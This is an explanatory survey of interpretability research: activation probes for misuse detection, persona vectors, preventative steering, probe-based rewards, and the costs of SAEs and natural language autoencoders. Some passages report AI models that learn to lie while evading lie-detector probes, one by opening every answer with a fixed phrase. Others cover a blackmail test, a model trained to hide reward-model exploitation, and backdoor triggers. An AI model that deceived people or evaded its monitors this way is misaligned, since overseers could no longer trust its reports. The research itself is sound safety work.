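The Gemini work built on an earlier study of a different problem. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six datasets from other sources. The probes performed about as well as monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion weights, while using about a millionth of the compute.

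With false alarms limited to 1 percent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe found 43 percent of the high-stakes ones and the best language model found 55 percent. The researchers therefore also recommend a cascade. Adding just 32 examples from the setting where the probe would run improved the probe noticeably, which fits Google's experience with training data.

The best rule for combining token scores differed, though. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from rules that use every token, including a plain average, and taking the highest token score usually did worse. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, while a single sentence can contain a request for an attack. To choose a rule, a developer needs to know how the property appears in text and how long the text will be.

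Anthropic also uses a probe with Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's study covers only what users send, but Anthropic's probe also checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it, which can expose a request that looks harmless until the answer begins. The probe is linear but uses activations from all of the model's layers, and it performed worse with fewer layers.

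Reading an unfinished answer creates a problem in training, because the label describes the whole exchange. Two conversations may open identically, with only one becoming harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50 percent throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weight each token's error by

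$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

With $\tau$ set to 1, a token with a smoothed score of +3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3, so low scores on the opening of a harmful exchange incur almost no penalty. The same weighting heavily penalises high scores in a harmless exchange.

When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the final score is a nearly equal mix of the two. Combining them makes sense because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's than a second language model's did. When Anthropic tried the system on a month of real Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of it to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier design in which a language model checked every exchange,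 though part of that saving came from other improvements. It used about an eighth as much computation as a cascade with language models for both stages.

Anthropic's system also did well against people paid to break it. In roughly 1,700 hours, they found one serious weakness but no single technique that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. The two companies tested different subjects, and Anthropic tested a complete system rather than a probe alone, so its result is not directly comparable with Google's, even though it looks much better.

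A newer probe from Reflection AI, another developer, outperformed a language model at detecting cyber misuse. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, split long agent transcripts into chunks and labelled each one, so that the probe could learn which parts were harmful. The probe also carries a memory from token to token. It caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7 percent for the language model, which read the text. Running the probe on a separate chip reduced the server's output by only 0.6 percent. The researchers had set both monitors to flag up to 5 percent of difficult harmless transcripts, which is far too many for automatic blocking in a consumer chatbot. The probe was also trained on labels from the same process that labelled the test, which probably helped it.

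### An alarm without an explanation

Google's probes, like the sleeper-agent probe described earlier, can raise an alarm but can't show what caused it. They don't lay out possible steps from prompt to answer, as the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku do. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cautions that a monitor can separate two sets of examples almost perfectly without identifying malicious content, since the sets may differ in some other way.

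Google's results suggest that a prompt's subject somewhat influences the score. The windowed probe flagged 6.7 percent of harmless short questions about security, nearly ten times its rate for ordinary prompts. Flash, which reads the text, had the same problem and flagged 14 percent of those questions. It would still be wrong to describe the probe's direction as Gemini's concept of malicious intent. The most accurate designs are also harder to interpret than a single direction, and nobody has explained what the gates in AlphaEvolve's final version respond to.

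This may not matter much for a filter, which needs only a reliable signal to stop a request. Repairing the model is harder. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied probes that predict when a model is about to state something false. It found that steering did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested.

The probe also doesn't change Gemini itself. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) distinguishes between training a model to follow its policies and "out-of-model mitigations" such as safety filters. A misuse probe belongs in the second group even though it reads the model's internals. Gemini remains just as able to help with an attack that the probe misses, unless Google also trains Gemini against the probe's score, which has its own risks. Because a new model has different activations, Google has to check the probe again, and probably retrain it, with each major update.

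Access to Gemini's internals mainly saves Google money here. The evidence of misuse is in the user's prompt, so a language model can detect it too, and Flash did so slightly more accurately than the probes. Probes could offer more when the text doesn't reveal the problem. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested them on sabotage and deception by the model itself, including cases where a monitor given only text must fail. The probes generalised well to those cases and beat every monitor given only the model's actions, but according to the study, false alarms may still be a problem in realistic use.

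## Using internal measurements during training

Google's misuse probes don't change Gemini itself, but researchers have also used similar internal measurements to change what a model learns, by choosing its training examples, adjusting its rewards or steering it during training. They have mostly worked with open models of 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and no developer appears to have reported training a production chatbot this way.

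### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that stands for a character trait, such as flattery. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025, in Anthropic research on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI found its persona features in GPT-4o by comparing two versions of the model, whereas a persona vector starts from a trait that the developer names. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, a plain-language description of the trait is enough to derive the vector automatically:

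1. **Write contrasting prompts.** One set of instructions asks the model to flatter the user, and the other tells it not to.
2. **Record.** The model answers the same questions under both sets, and the researchers save its activations.
3. **Subtract.** The vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Because the questions are the same in both groups, their subject matter largely cancels out.

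A developer can then use the vector as a probe. If a model's average projection onto the flattery vector rises during fine-tuning, the model is probably drifting towards flattery. The developer can also predict this drift before training by comparing each answer in the training data with the one the model would have written itself:

$$I(x, y) = v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the training answer, $y'$ is the model's own answer, and $a$ is the activation for each answer. Suppose a training answer that praises a bad business plan has a projection of 4, and the model's own answer has a projection of 1. The score is 3, so training on this example should make the model more flattering. A wedding toast might also have a projection of 4, but if the model's own toast does too, the score is 0 and training on it should add little flattery. The average score forecasts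 the effect of the whole dataset, and the examples to remove are those with the highest scores.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested persona vectors on two open models and found that the standard method couldn't extract a direction for some traits. In such cases, a vector from a related, fine-tuned version of the model could work instead.

### Ranking training data by its effect on a direction

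The persona vector score only compares activations, so it ignores how training on an example would change the model's weights. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combine persona vectors with influence functions, an established way to estimate what would change if one training example counted slightly more. Influence functions usually measure the effect on one particular answer, and they often pick out examples that merely share its wording. Concept Influence measures the effect on a direction instead:

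$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

The last term is the gradient of the loss on training example $z$, which shows how the example would change each weight in $\theta$. The first gradient shows how each weight affects $f_v(x)$, the projection onto $v$ for a test prompt $x$. The matrix $H$ adjusts for how sharply the training loss curves, and the minus sign accounts for training moving the weights against the gradient. A high score means the example should increase the trait.

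To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, in which half the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mathematical mistakes. They removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained the models, and had another model grade their answers for evil or flattery.

Removing these examples substantially reduced the bad trait, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. The persona vector score also did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice, but was less reliable for the mathematical mistakes. In a reverse test, training on only the 10 to 20 percent of examples with the highest scores could make a model more evil than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the grader's evil score rose from about 1 to about 10 out of 100.

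Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the compute-intensive calculation of $H^{-1}$. The persona vector score took 142 seconds. A simpler version, which projects the training answer onto the vector without using the model's own answer, took 57 seconds.

The simple projection gave the best result on real data. Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B, a base model, on conversations that volunteers wrote for the Open Assistant project, 2 to 3 percent of which were toxic. Training on all the data raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the safest 5 percent, as ranked by the projection, gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This used far less data but prevented little harm, because the evil score was close to zero throughout.

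A developer may not know which trait to look for. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) search for unexpected traits a model might learn from preference data, which pairs a preferred answer to each prompt with a rejected one. They run an SAE on both answers, group related features, and look for groups that are more active in one answer than the other. They used this method on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, to forecast how each group would change before they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data. The forecasts explained about 90 percent of the variation in how much each group changed. Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt explained 58 percent.

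The method showed that some preferred answers in Dolci complied with unsafe requests. As expected from this, the trained model refused fewer harmful requests than it had before training. Some preferred answers also flattered users who proposed speculative theories in physics. Reading the data could have revealed both problems, but some of these groups of answers made up only about 0.1 percent of it, so a reader would have needed to know where to look.

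### Why steering a finished model is seldom enough

A developer with a persona vector could skip retraining and subtract the vector whenever the chatbot runs. But it is hard to know in advance whether a vector will control the behaviour its label suggests. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results from May, describes two features that seem to represent the colour green. Both are active when a prompt asks for the colour of grass and promote words such as "green". Inhibiting one changes the model's answer to "red", but inhibiting the other has no effect.

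The two features have different effects because they influence different later features. The feature that changes the answer feeds into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other mostly feeds into features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green while steering against the second feature, the model gave the code for blue.

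They then tested whether these connections can predict which features will steer the model's answer. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features. The score was the average position of the correct feature, where 0 is always first, 1 is always last, and random guessing gives 0.5. Features are usually labelled from the texts on which they are most active, but with only those texts, Opus 4.7 scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words that each feature promotes improved the score to 0.446, and then adding the downstream connections improved it to 0.355. Even the best predictions were poor, but the groups were chosen to be confusing, so they don't show how common the problem is.

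The same problem affects safety work on production models. In a blackmail test, Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Anthropic's researchers found several features related to desperation, but only one made the model resort to blackmail when they increased it. Its connections suggested that it was related to acting on desperation, while the others seemed to be related to talking about it. A developer who suppressed one of the others might not make the model any safer.

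Even a direction that works can have side effects. Steering often leaves general knowledge intact. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that steering personality traits in two models with 8 billion weights left their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, close to normal. But Goyal and Daumé's steered models also passed checks of this kind and were still easier to jailbreak.

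Steering may also achieve only part of what training would. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, identified the features that reinforcement learning on mathematics had strengthened in Qwen2.5-1.5B, then added them to the original model. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5 to 19 percent, about the same as after a short period of training. Most of this gain came from better formatting, and stronger steering reduced the gain. Longer training also improved the model's mathematics, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30 to 41 percent.

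### Steering during training so that the model needn't learn a trait

Chen and colleagues' persona vectors can also be used to prevent a model from learning an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. In this method, called preventative steering, the developer steers the model towards the trait during fine-tuning and stops when training ends. This works because training changes the weights only to close the gap between the model's behaviour and the training data. If steering already makes the model as flattering as the data, training does not change the weights in that direction.

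Suppose a model flatters in 20 percent of its answers and the training data does so in 80 percent. In log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, these rates are −1.39 and +1.39, so ordinary training has to add 2.77. If the effects of steering and training simply add up, the possible outcomes are:

| Added by steering | Left for the weights to learn | Flattery after steering stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 80% |
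| 2.00 | 0.77 | 35% |
| 2.77 | 0 | 20% |

The model can still learn other things from the same answers, such as facts, because steering does not supply those.

Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" a concept, and they compare several ways to do it. One is a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted trait. Another is to leave out the tokens that express it. They also try reward shaping, which subtracts the trait's score from the reward:

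$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s(x, y)$$

Here $s$ is a reading from the model's activations, such as the projection onto a persona vector, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

To test these methods, the researchers planted traits such as overconfidence and excessive cheerfulness in 5 percent of the prompts used to train Llama-3.1-8B. One was a habit of mentioning goblins, which then appeared in half the model's answers to a set of benchmark questions. Steering, reward shaping and the special prompt all substantially reduced the planted traits. Leaving out tokens was less reliable for broad traits, which no single word identifies.

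Results on the unaltered Dolci data were more mixed. The researchers tried to prevent the loss of refusals in four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Reward shaping worked most consistently. It increased refusals of harmful requests without making the models refuse more harmless ones, and it mostly preserved the gains in general ability from the preference training.

Steering did worse at first. To strengthen refusal, the researchers steered against it on the preferred answers, so that the model would have to learn to refuse more strongly to compensate. The refusal direction then had less effect on the trained model, and recomputing the direction only partly restored that effect. They got better results by steering towards refusal on the rejected answers. The steering accounted for the refusals in those answers, so the model didn't learn from the data that refusing is bad. A developer who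 uses a direction in training should therefore check that it still works before using it in an audit.

Flattery was also difficult to prevent. The researchers' best intervention reduced flattery about physics on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. On general tests of flattery, Llama-3.1-8B already scored high before the preference training. Increasing the penalty brought its score back to roughly that level, and a very large penalty damaged its general ability without reducing flattery further. These methods can keep a model from learning more of a trait, but they may not remove what it learned in an earlier stage of training.

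They also tend to affect related traits. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted bold text, for example, the model also used fewer tables and emojis. Methods based on SAE features were more selective, but they reduced the targeted habit less. An SAE may divide bold text among several features for different contexts, so suppressing one leaves the rest.

### Rewarding corrections with a probe

Goodfire, the interpretability company, used probes to train a model to correct its own false claims. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open chat model from Google, on about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro find the factual claims in Gemma's answers and check them with web searches. They used its verdicts to train attention probes on Gemma's activations, then used the probes in four steps:

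1. **Find a claim.** One probe marks where each factual claim begins and ends.
2. **Judge it.** A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is false. If it is above 0.7, the system intervenes.
3. **Respond.** In a separate context, Gemma decides whether to keep, withdraw or correct the claim, and writes a suitable statement.
4. **Reward.** One probe scores withdrawals and another scores corrections. The reward multiplies this score by ratings of whether the statement is clear and relevant, which the original Gemma supplies.

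A good withdrawal is easier to write than a good correction, because the model doesn't have to know the right answer. The model might have learned to withdraw everything, so the researchers adjusted the reward to keep about 40 withdrawals for every 60 corrections.

After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the full system made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original Gemma. For every 100 false claims from the original model, the results were:

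| What happened | False claims |
|---|---|
| The trained model no longer made them | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the answer made the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| The model corrected or withdrew them | 13 |
| They remained | 42 |

Only the first row shows an improvement in the model by itself. The other two depend on running probes while the model writes, inserting corrections into its answers, and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. When the trained model's corrections were kept out of the answer, the reduction was 31 percent. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but without the training, did about as well. Much of the headline figure therefore comes from the monitoring and correction system around the model.

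Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had improved its score without becoming more useful. It made about as many claims per answer as before training, averaging 63.4 compared with 63.6. Inserting corrections made it more cautious, reducing the average to 59.1. Scores on most of ten standard benchmarks hardly changed, though MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9 percent of the time.

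The probes also produced better rewards than Gemma's own written ratings. When the researchers sampled 256 corrections and chose among them, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those based on the ratings. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about its mistakes that is missing from its ratings. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every statement.

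The main weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final answers. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes may have learned the same error, and the result would still look like an improvement, although the researchers did audit its verdicts by hand. Separately, repeated corrections occasionally turned an answer into nonsense.

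This addresses hallucination more directly than the fix suggested by Claude 3.5 Haiku's known-name circuit, because the probes test individual claims rather than whether a name is familiar. However, they detected only 56 percent of the false claims at test time.

### Whether a model learns to fool the detector

Many safety researchers think that developers should never reward a model based on a probe's readings. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two of the best-known statements of this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Zvi Mowshowitz calls the practice "the most forbidden technique", and argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and use interpretability only to find out how the model produced it.

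They argue that a model can get a clean reading either by stopping the bad behaviour or by continuing it in a form the detector misses. Both earn the same reward, so training favours whichever is easier to find. If that is the second, the bad behaviour remains and the developer has lost one way of detecting it. For example, Anthropic uses internal readings of test awareness to judge how far to trust Claude's results on safety tests. If it also rewarded Claude for low readings, a low reading might mean only that Claude had learned to represent tests differently.

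Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one prompt, a company's chief financial officer asks an assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children. They trained a linear probe to recognise lies, using 5 percent of the examples, and then used the probe to label the rest. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1. These scores imitate careless human raters, who prefer a pleasing lie to the truth unless something warns them.

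If the detector catches a share $d$ of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

$$2(1 - d) - d = 2 - 3d$$

When $d$ is 70 percent, the expected reward for lying is −0.1 points, much less than the 1 point for telling the truth. Lying earns a higher reward than honesty only if the model learns which lies go undetected.

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries out several answers of its own. When the detector caught less than about 70 percent of lies, models trained with GRPO lied in over 85 percent of their answers and nearly always escaped the detector. When the detector caught 95 percent, a model lied in only 8 percent. Another method, DPO, trains on fixed pairs of answers, so the model can't experiment. With realistic detectors, models trained with DPO lied in less than 25 percent of their answers.

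The amount of lying also depended on the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90 percent of answers. At the weakest setting, the model began every answer with the same odd phrase about "responding with caution", which apparently kept the detector from catching the lies.

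Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found less evidence of evasion. They used DPO to make Gemma-3-1B less toxic, choosing the preferred answers with either linear probes or an ordinary classifier that reads the text. Afterwards, they measured how often other probes ranked a toxic answer above a harmless one:

| Preferred answers chosen by | Toxic answers | Held-out probes | Probes retrained afterwards |
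|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 87% | 77% |
| One probe | 14% | 94% | 93% |
| Ten probes | 15% | 99% | 99% |

The original model's answers were toxic 23 percent of the time. Training on probe scores reduced toxicity slightly less than training with the text classifier did, but toxicity remained easier to detect than after classifier training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model had to preserve the difference between toxic and harmless answers to learn from the probe scores. The results come from one training run and 100 test prompts, and toxicity is easy to see in text, so they provide little evidence about hidden deception.

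When Wehner and Fritz instead added a probe's score to the training loss, the probe became slightly less accurate, but retrained probes mostly recovered the lost accuracy. This is a harsher test because the gradient passes through the probe and shows how to change the activations to lower its score. They also cite Gupta and Jenner, who found that models trained with reinforcement learning could evade standard linear probes but not probes that use attention or the highest token score.

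Goodfire's 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* acknowledges that the simplest versions fail. If the data requires a concept, removing one direction for that concept from each training update eventually stops working, because the model learns another way to express it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw something similar when misalignment returned after they had blocked the features behind it. Goodfire proposes to avoid working against what the data rewards. Preventative steering does this, since training doesn't reward the model for hiding the trait.

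For the hallucination work, Goodfire ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The probes never read the activations of the model in training, so it couldn't evade them by changing those activations. When the researchers later ran the same probes on the trained model, the probes selected equally good corrections. This is encouraging, but Cundy and Gleave also evaluated their detector on the original model's activations, and their models evaded it by rewording their lies. Goodfire's result probably also depended on accurate probes and on a task where writing a good correction was easier than finding a misleading one.

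The most common proposal is to keep some detectors out of training. A developer could train with one probe and check the model with another that had no influence on the reward. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) similarly uses a probe to train models to describe their reasoning more accurately, and a separate measure to check that the improvement is real. Cundy and Gleave also recommend held-out monitoring, along with a detector that catches over 90 percent of lies, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model, and training methods that limit experimentation.

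Two probes trained on similar data may miss the same faults, though, so a different kind of tool would be a better check. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, during training, and saving slower ones, such as activation oracles, for a thorough examination before release. The company acknowledges that even different tools might fail together, because many interpretability tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts. Retraining the detector every few hundred steps is riskier. It could restore accuracy for a while, but it would also reward the model each time it produced a form of the fault that the newest detector missed.

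Byrnes agrees that the objection applies to today's language models but defends research on a different design. He proposes separating a system's beliefs from its desires and letting the reward change only the desires, so that training doesn't directly distort the beliefs that the detector reads. Chatbots have no such separation. He also concedes that if the system happened to deceive someone without triggering the detector, the reward would still reinforce the deception.

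It is unclear how these results would carry over to a model the size of Claude or ChatGPT. Cundy and Gleave found that lie detectors become more accurate in larger models, which should make honesty easier to reward. But they expect larger models to learn what the detector misses from fewer undetected lies. In their experiments, a strong penalty for moving away from the original model kept models honest when the detector was mediocre, but developers of reasoning models tend to use weaker penalties.

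## What it takes to explain a frontier model, and who can do it

The experiments that used internal measurements in training mostly involved small open models, partly because frontier models cost more to study and few people have access to their internals. The extra cost depends on the tool. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running a chatbot, but describing every activation in words costs hundreds of times as much as processing the conversation.

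### Computing costs

The clearest published figure for training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) comes from Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on two machines, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips:

$$1.5 \text{ days} \times 24 \text{ hours} \times 16 \text{ chips} = 576 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

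In that time the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose from 0.38 to 0.71. The figure doesn't include the supervised warm start.

Much of the work goes into writing descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLA for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, for 500 rounds, with a batch size of 256 and eight descriptions per activation. If the batch size counts activations, the verbalizer wrote about a million descriptions. Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target, so each description takes more compute when the target is larger.

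Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the process may take too much time and computing power at frontier scale. A rough calculation suggests that a large company could afford it. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of weights and an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the Gemma run would cost about $1,700, and the same run on a model with a trillion weights would take about 21,000 GPU-hours and cost $64,000. Failed runs, the warm start and staff would add to this, perhaps several times over. The total would still be small for a company that trains such models, and Anthropic did train an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, but it would be a serious obstacle for most university groups.

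Running the tool is a bigger problem for the companies. An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens with a model as large as the chatbot. The following estimates compare the tools for a model with 27 billion weights and activations of about 5,000 numbers. They assume that the model uses each weight once per token:

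| What runs | Multiplications per token read | Compared with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot itself | 27 billion | 1 |
| Linear probe | 5,000 | About one five-millionth |
| SAE with a million features | 5 billion | About a fifth |
| NLA | 13.5 trillion | About 500 times |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) therefore adds some compute, but little enough that a developer can run it on a lot of text. A developer who only wants to monitor a few known features can often compute just those, which takes about as much compute as running a few probes. Goodfire's staff said on the podcast Latent Space that their probes add almost no delay, as we would expect from this arithmetic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that SAEs or probes might be practical on every token of a production reinforcement learning run, whereas NLAs are not.

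Training an SAE is also easier to scale, because the target model only has to process text while software saves its activations. The target's weights don't change, and no second language model is involved. But storage becomes a problem, because saving 7,000 two-byte numbers for each of a billion tokens takes 14 terabytes for one layer.

Several groups have trained SAEs on very large models. Anthropic did so for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and Goodfire's *under the hood of a reasoning model* describes two for DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion weights. Goodfire trained one on general reasoning problems and the other on mathematics. Its *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes applying the company's core techniques to Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights, in a single overnight run. Goodfire's engineers modified the software that serves the model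 so that it also saved activations. The run shows that size alone no longer prevents this kind of work, though the cost depends on how many chips were running.

Researchers have also found ways to get descriptions in words with less compute. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe the features of an existing SAE. Training its largest version, which has 27 billion weights, took about 8 GPU-hours (two hours on four A100s, an older Nvidia chip), not counting the compute used to train the SAE.

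Another approach, PastLens, trains a model to reproduce the words that came just before an activation, then fine-tunes it to answer questions about activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared this with starting from an NLA for Opus 4.6. PastLens often did about as well with less computing power. Both kinds of model gave unreliable answers, with scores that changed by up to 10 percent when the researchers reworded the question. On one test, the PastLens models with the most training tried to reproduce the earlier text instead of answering the question.

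### What the tools miss

Spending more on a tool doesn't guarantee that it will find what matters. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives several reasons why SAEs miss concepts. One concept may be split among many features, so that no single feature looks important. A specialised feature may also absorb a general one. For example, a feature for European capitals might not activate on "Paris" because a feature for Paris already covers it. The training text may contain too few examples of the concept. Even if the SAE's dictionary contains the right direction, the fast encoder may pick other features to reconstruct the activation.

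Small design choices can greatly affect how well an SAE works. The survey describes an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. An SAE that kept 20 features per input recovered 98.4 percent of them, but one that kept 50 recovered only 23.4 percent. Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so researchers can't check the setting this way. Some common measures of quality don't help either, because in several tests they gave similar scores to SAEs trained on real models and SAEs trained on models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

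An experiment on a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how much an SAE's training text matters. Anthropic researchers had trained this model to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to hide this. It had learned about the flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. In earlier work, an automated investigator could uncover the hidden objective with an SAE trained on text that included those documents, but not with an SAE trained without them. An SAE that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model.

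Their NLA was trained on the same generic text but did mention biases in reward models, sometimes naming the Oxford study. This is probably because it started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained the knowledge. Starting from a copy helps with coverage but makes it harder to tell which parts of the NLA's output come from the activation and which come from its own weights.

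The choice of layer mattered just as much. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual preferences, but never the idea that connected them. Anthropic used NLAs at that later depth for most of its work on Opus 4.6. A motive they don't mention may still be visible at another layer, and checking several layers means training several NLAs.

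Reconstruction scores give little warning of such gaps. Suppose that a model's activations vary along two directions, with a variance of 9 for the subject of the conversation and 1 for whether the model is about to refuse. A description that captures the subject perfectly and leaves out the refusal has an FVE of

$$1 - \frac{1}{9 + 1} = 0.9$$

This score is higher than the 0.6 to 0.8 that the Claude NLAs reached, yet the description is useless to someone studying refusals. The part missing from the Claude NLAs' descriptions could be noise or could be what determines the model's answer.

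Some information might also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor trigger, such as the sleeper agent's. A model may be unable to state its own trigger even when other tools can detect it, and a verbalizer built from that model might be unable to state it either. They call this speculative and say it hasn't been a barrier in their audits so far, though an audit wouldn't necessarily reveal this fault. NLAs may capture information that isn't stored along a straight direction, which SAEs and linear probes can miss. But NLAs can't show how the model combines information from layer to layer, so they don't replace attribution graphs.

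### Long transcripts

Chatbots now spend much of their time on long tasks, calling tools, reading files and writing thousands of words of reasoning. But most interpretability methods examine one token at a time. An attribution graph, for example, explains the choice of a single token and can take a person hours to interpret.

Long reasoning makes this worse, because the model's final answer depends on text it wrote earlier. A graph for the answer can trace it back to a sentence in the reasoning, but explaining why the model wrote that sentence takes another graph. If the choice that led to a mistake came 20,000 tokens earlier, someone has to find that choice before they can graph it.

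SAEs can process long transcripts but produce far too much to read. With 64 active features per token, a reply of 1,000 tokens gives 64,000 readings, many of them about grammar or particular words. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme reported preliminary results from a simple response, the turn-averaged SAE. They average the activations over one whole turn of a conversation, from either the user or the assistant:

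$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the turn. They then train an SAE on these averages, so a reply of any length gives one set of active features.

They tested the idea on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95. The strongest features from an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic. The strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers in number puzzles, which is much closer to what a developer would want to know. The turn-averaged features stayed informative on turns 150 times longer than the average in training.

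Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two kinds of SAE. It picked the right turn from a set of ten 74 percent of the time using turn-averaged features and 95 percent of the time using ordinary features, which often reveal specific words. But it preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77 percent of the time.

An event that affects only a few tokens almost disappears from the average, as with Google's averaging probes. Turn-averaged features therefore work better for properties that last a whole reply, such as distress or a mistaken approach, than for one decisive moment. They could still help a developer choose which of several hundred turns to examine with a slower tool.

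### Keeping the tools up to date

A developer also has to repeat some of this work when the model changes. Two models trained separately use different directions for the same concept, so a direction copied from one has no particular meaning in the other. Fine-tuning changes a model much less, and many tools survive it:

| Tool | Fine-tuned version of the same model | New model trained from scratch |
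|---|---|---|
| Probe | Test again, and retrain if accuracy has fallen | Retrain on labelled examples |
| Jacobian lens | Recompute if needed | Recompute from about 1,000 prompts |
| SAE or transcoder | Usually reusable after light training | Retrain, and label the features again |
| NLA | Usually reusable | Retrain both language models |

Anthropic's NLAs seem to work on the original pretrained model as well as on later snapshots, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they didn't study this carefully.

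Outside researchers have tested it more directly with "taboo" models, which they fine-tune to hint at a secret word without using it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training a new verbalizer for every fine-tuned copy would cost more than the audit. It therefore applied unmodified existing verbalizers to twelve taboo models built from four base models, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The descriptions included the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. The word never appears in the text, so the verbalizers can't have copied it, but they may have inferred it from the hints.

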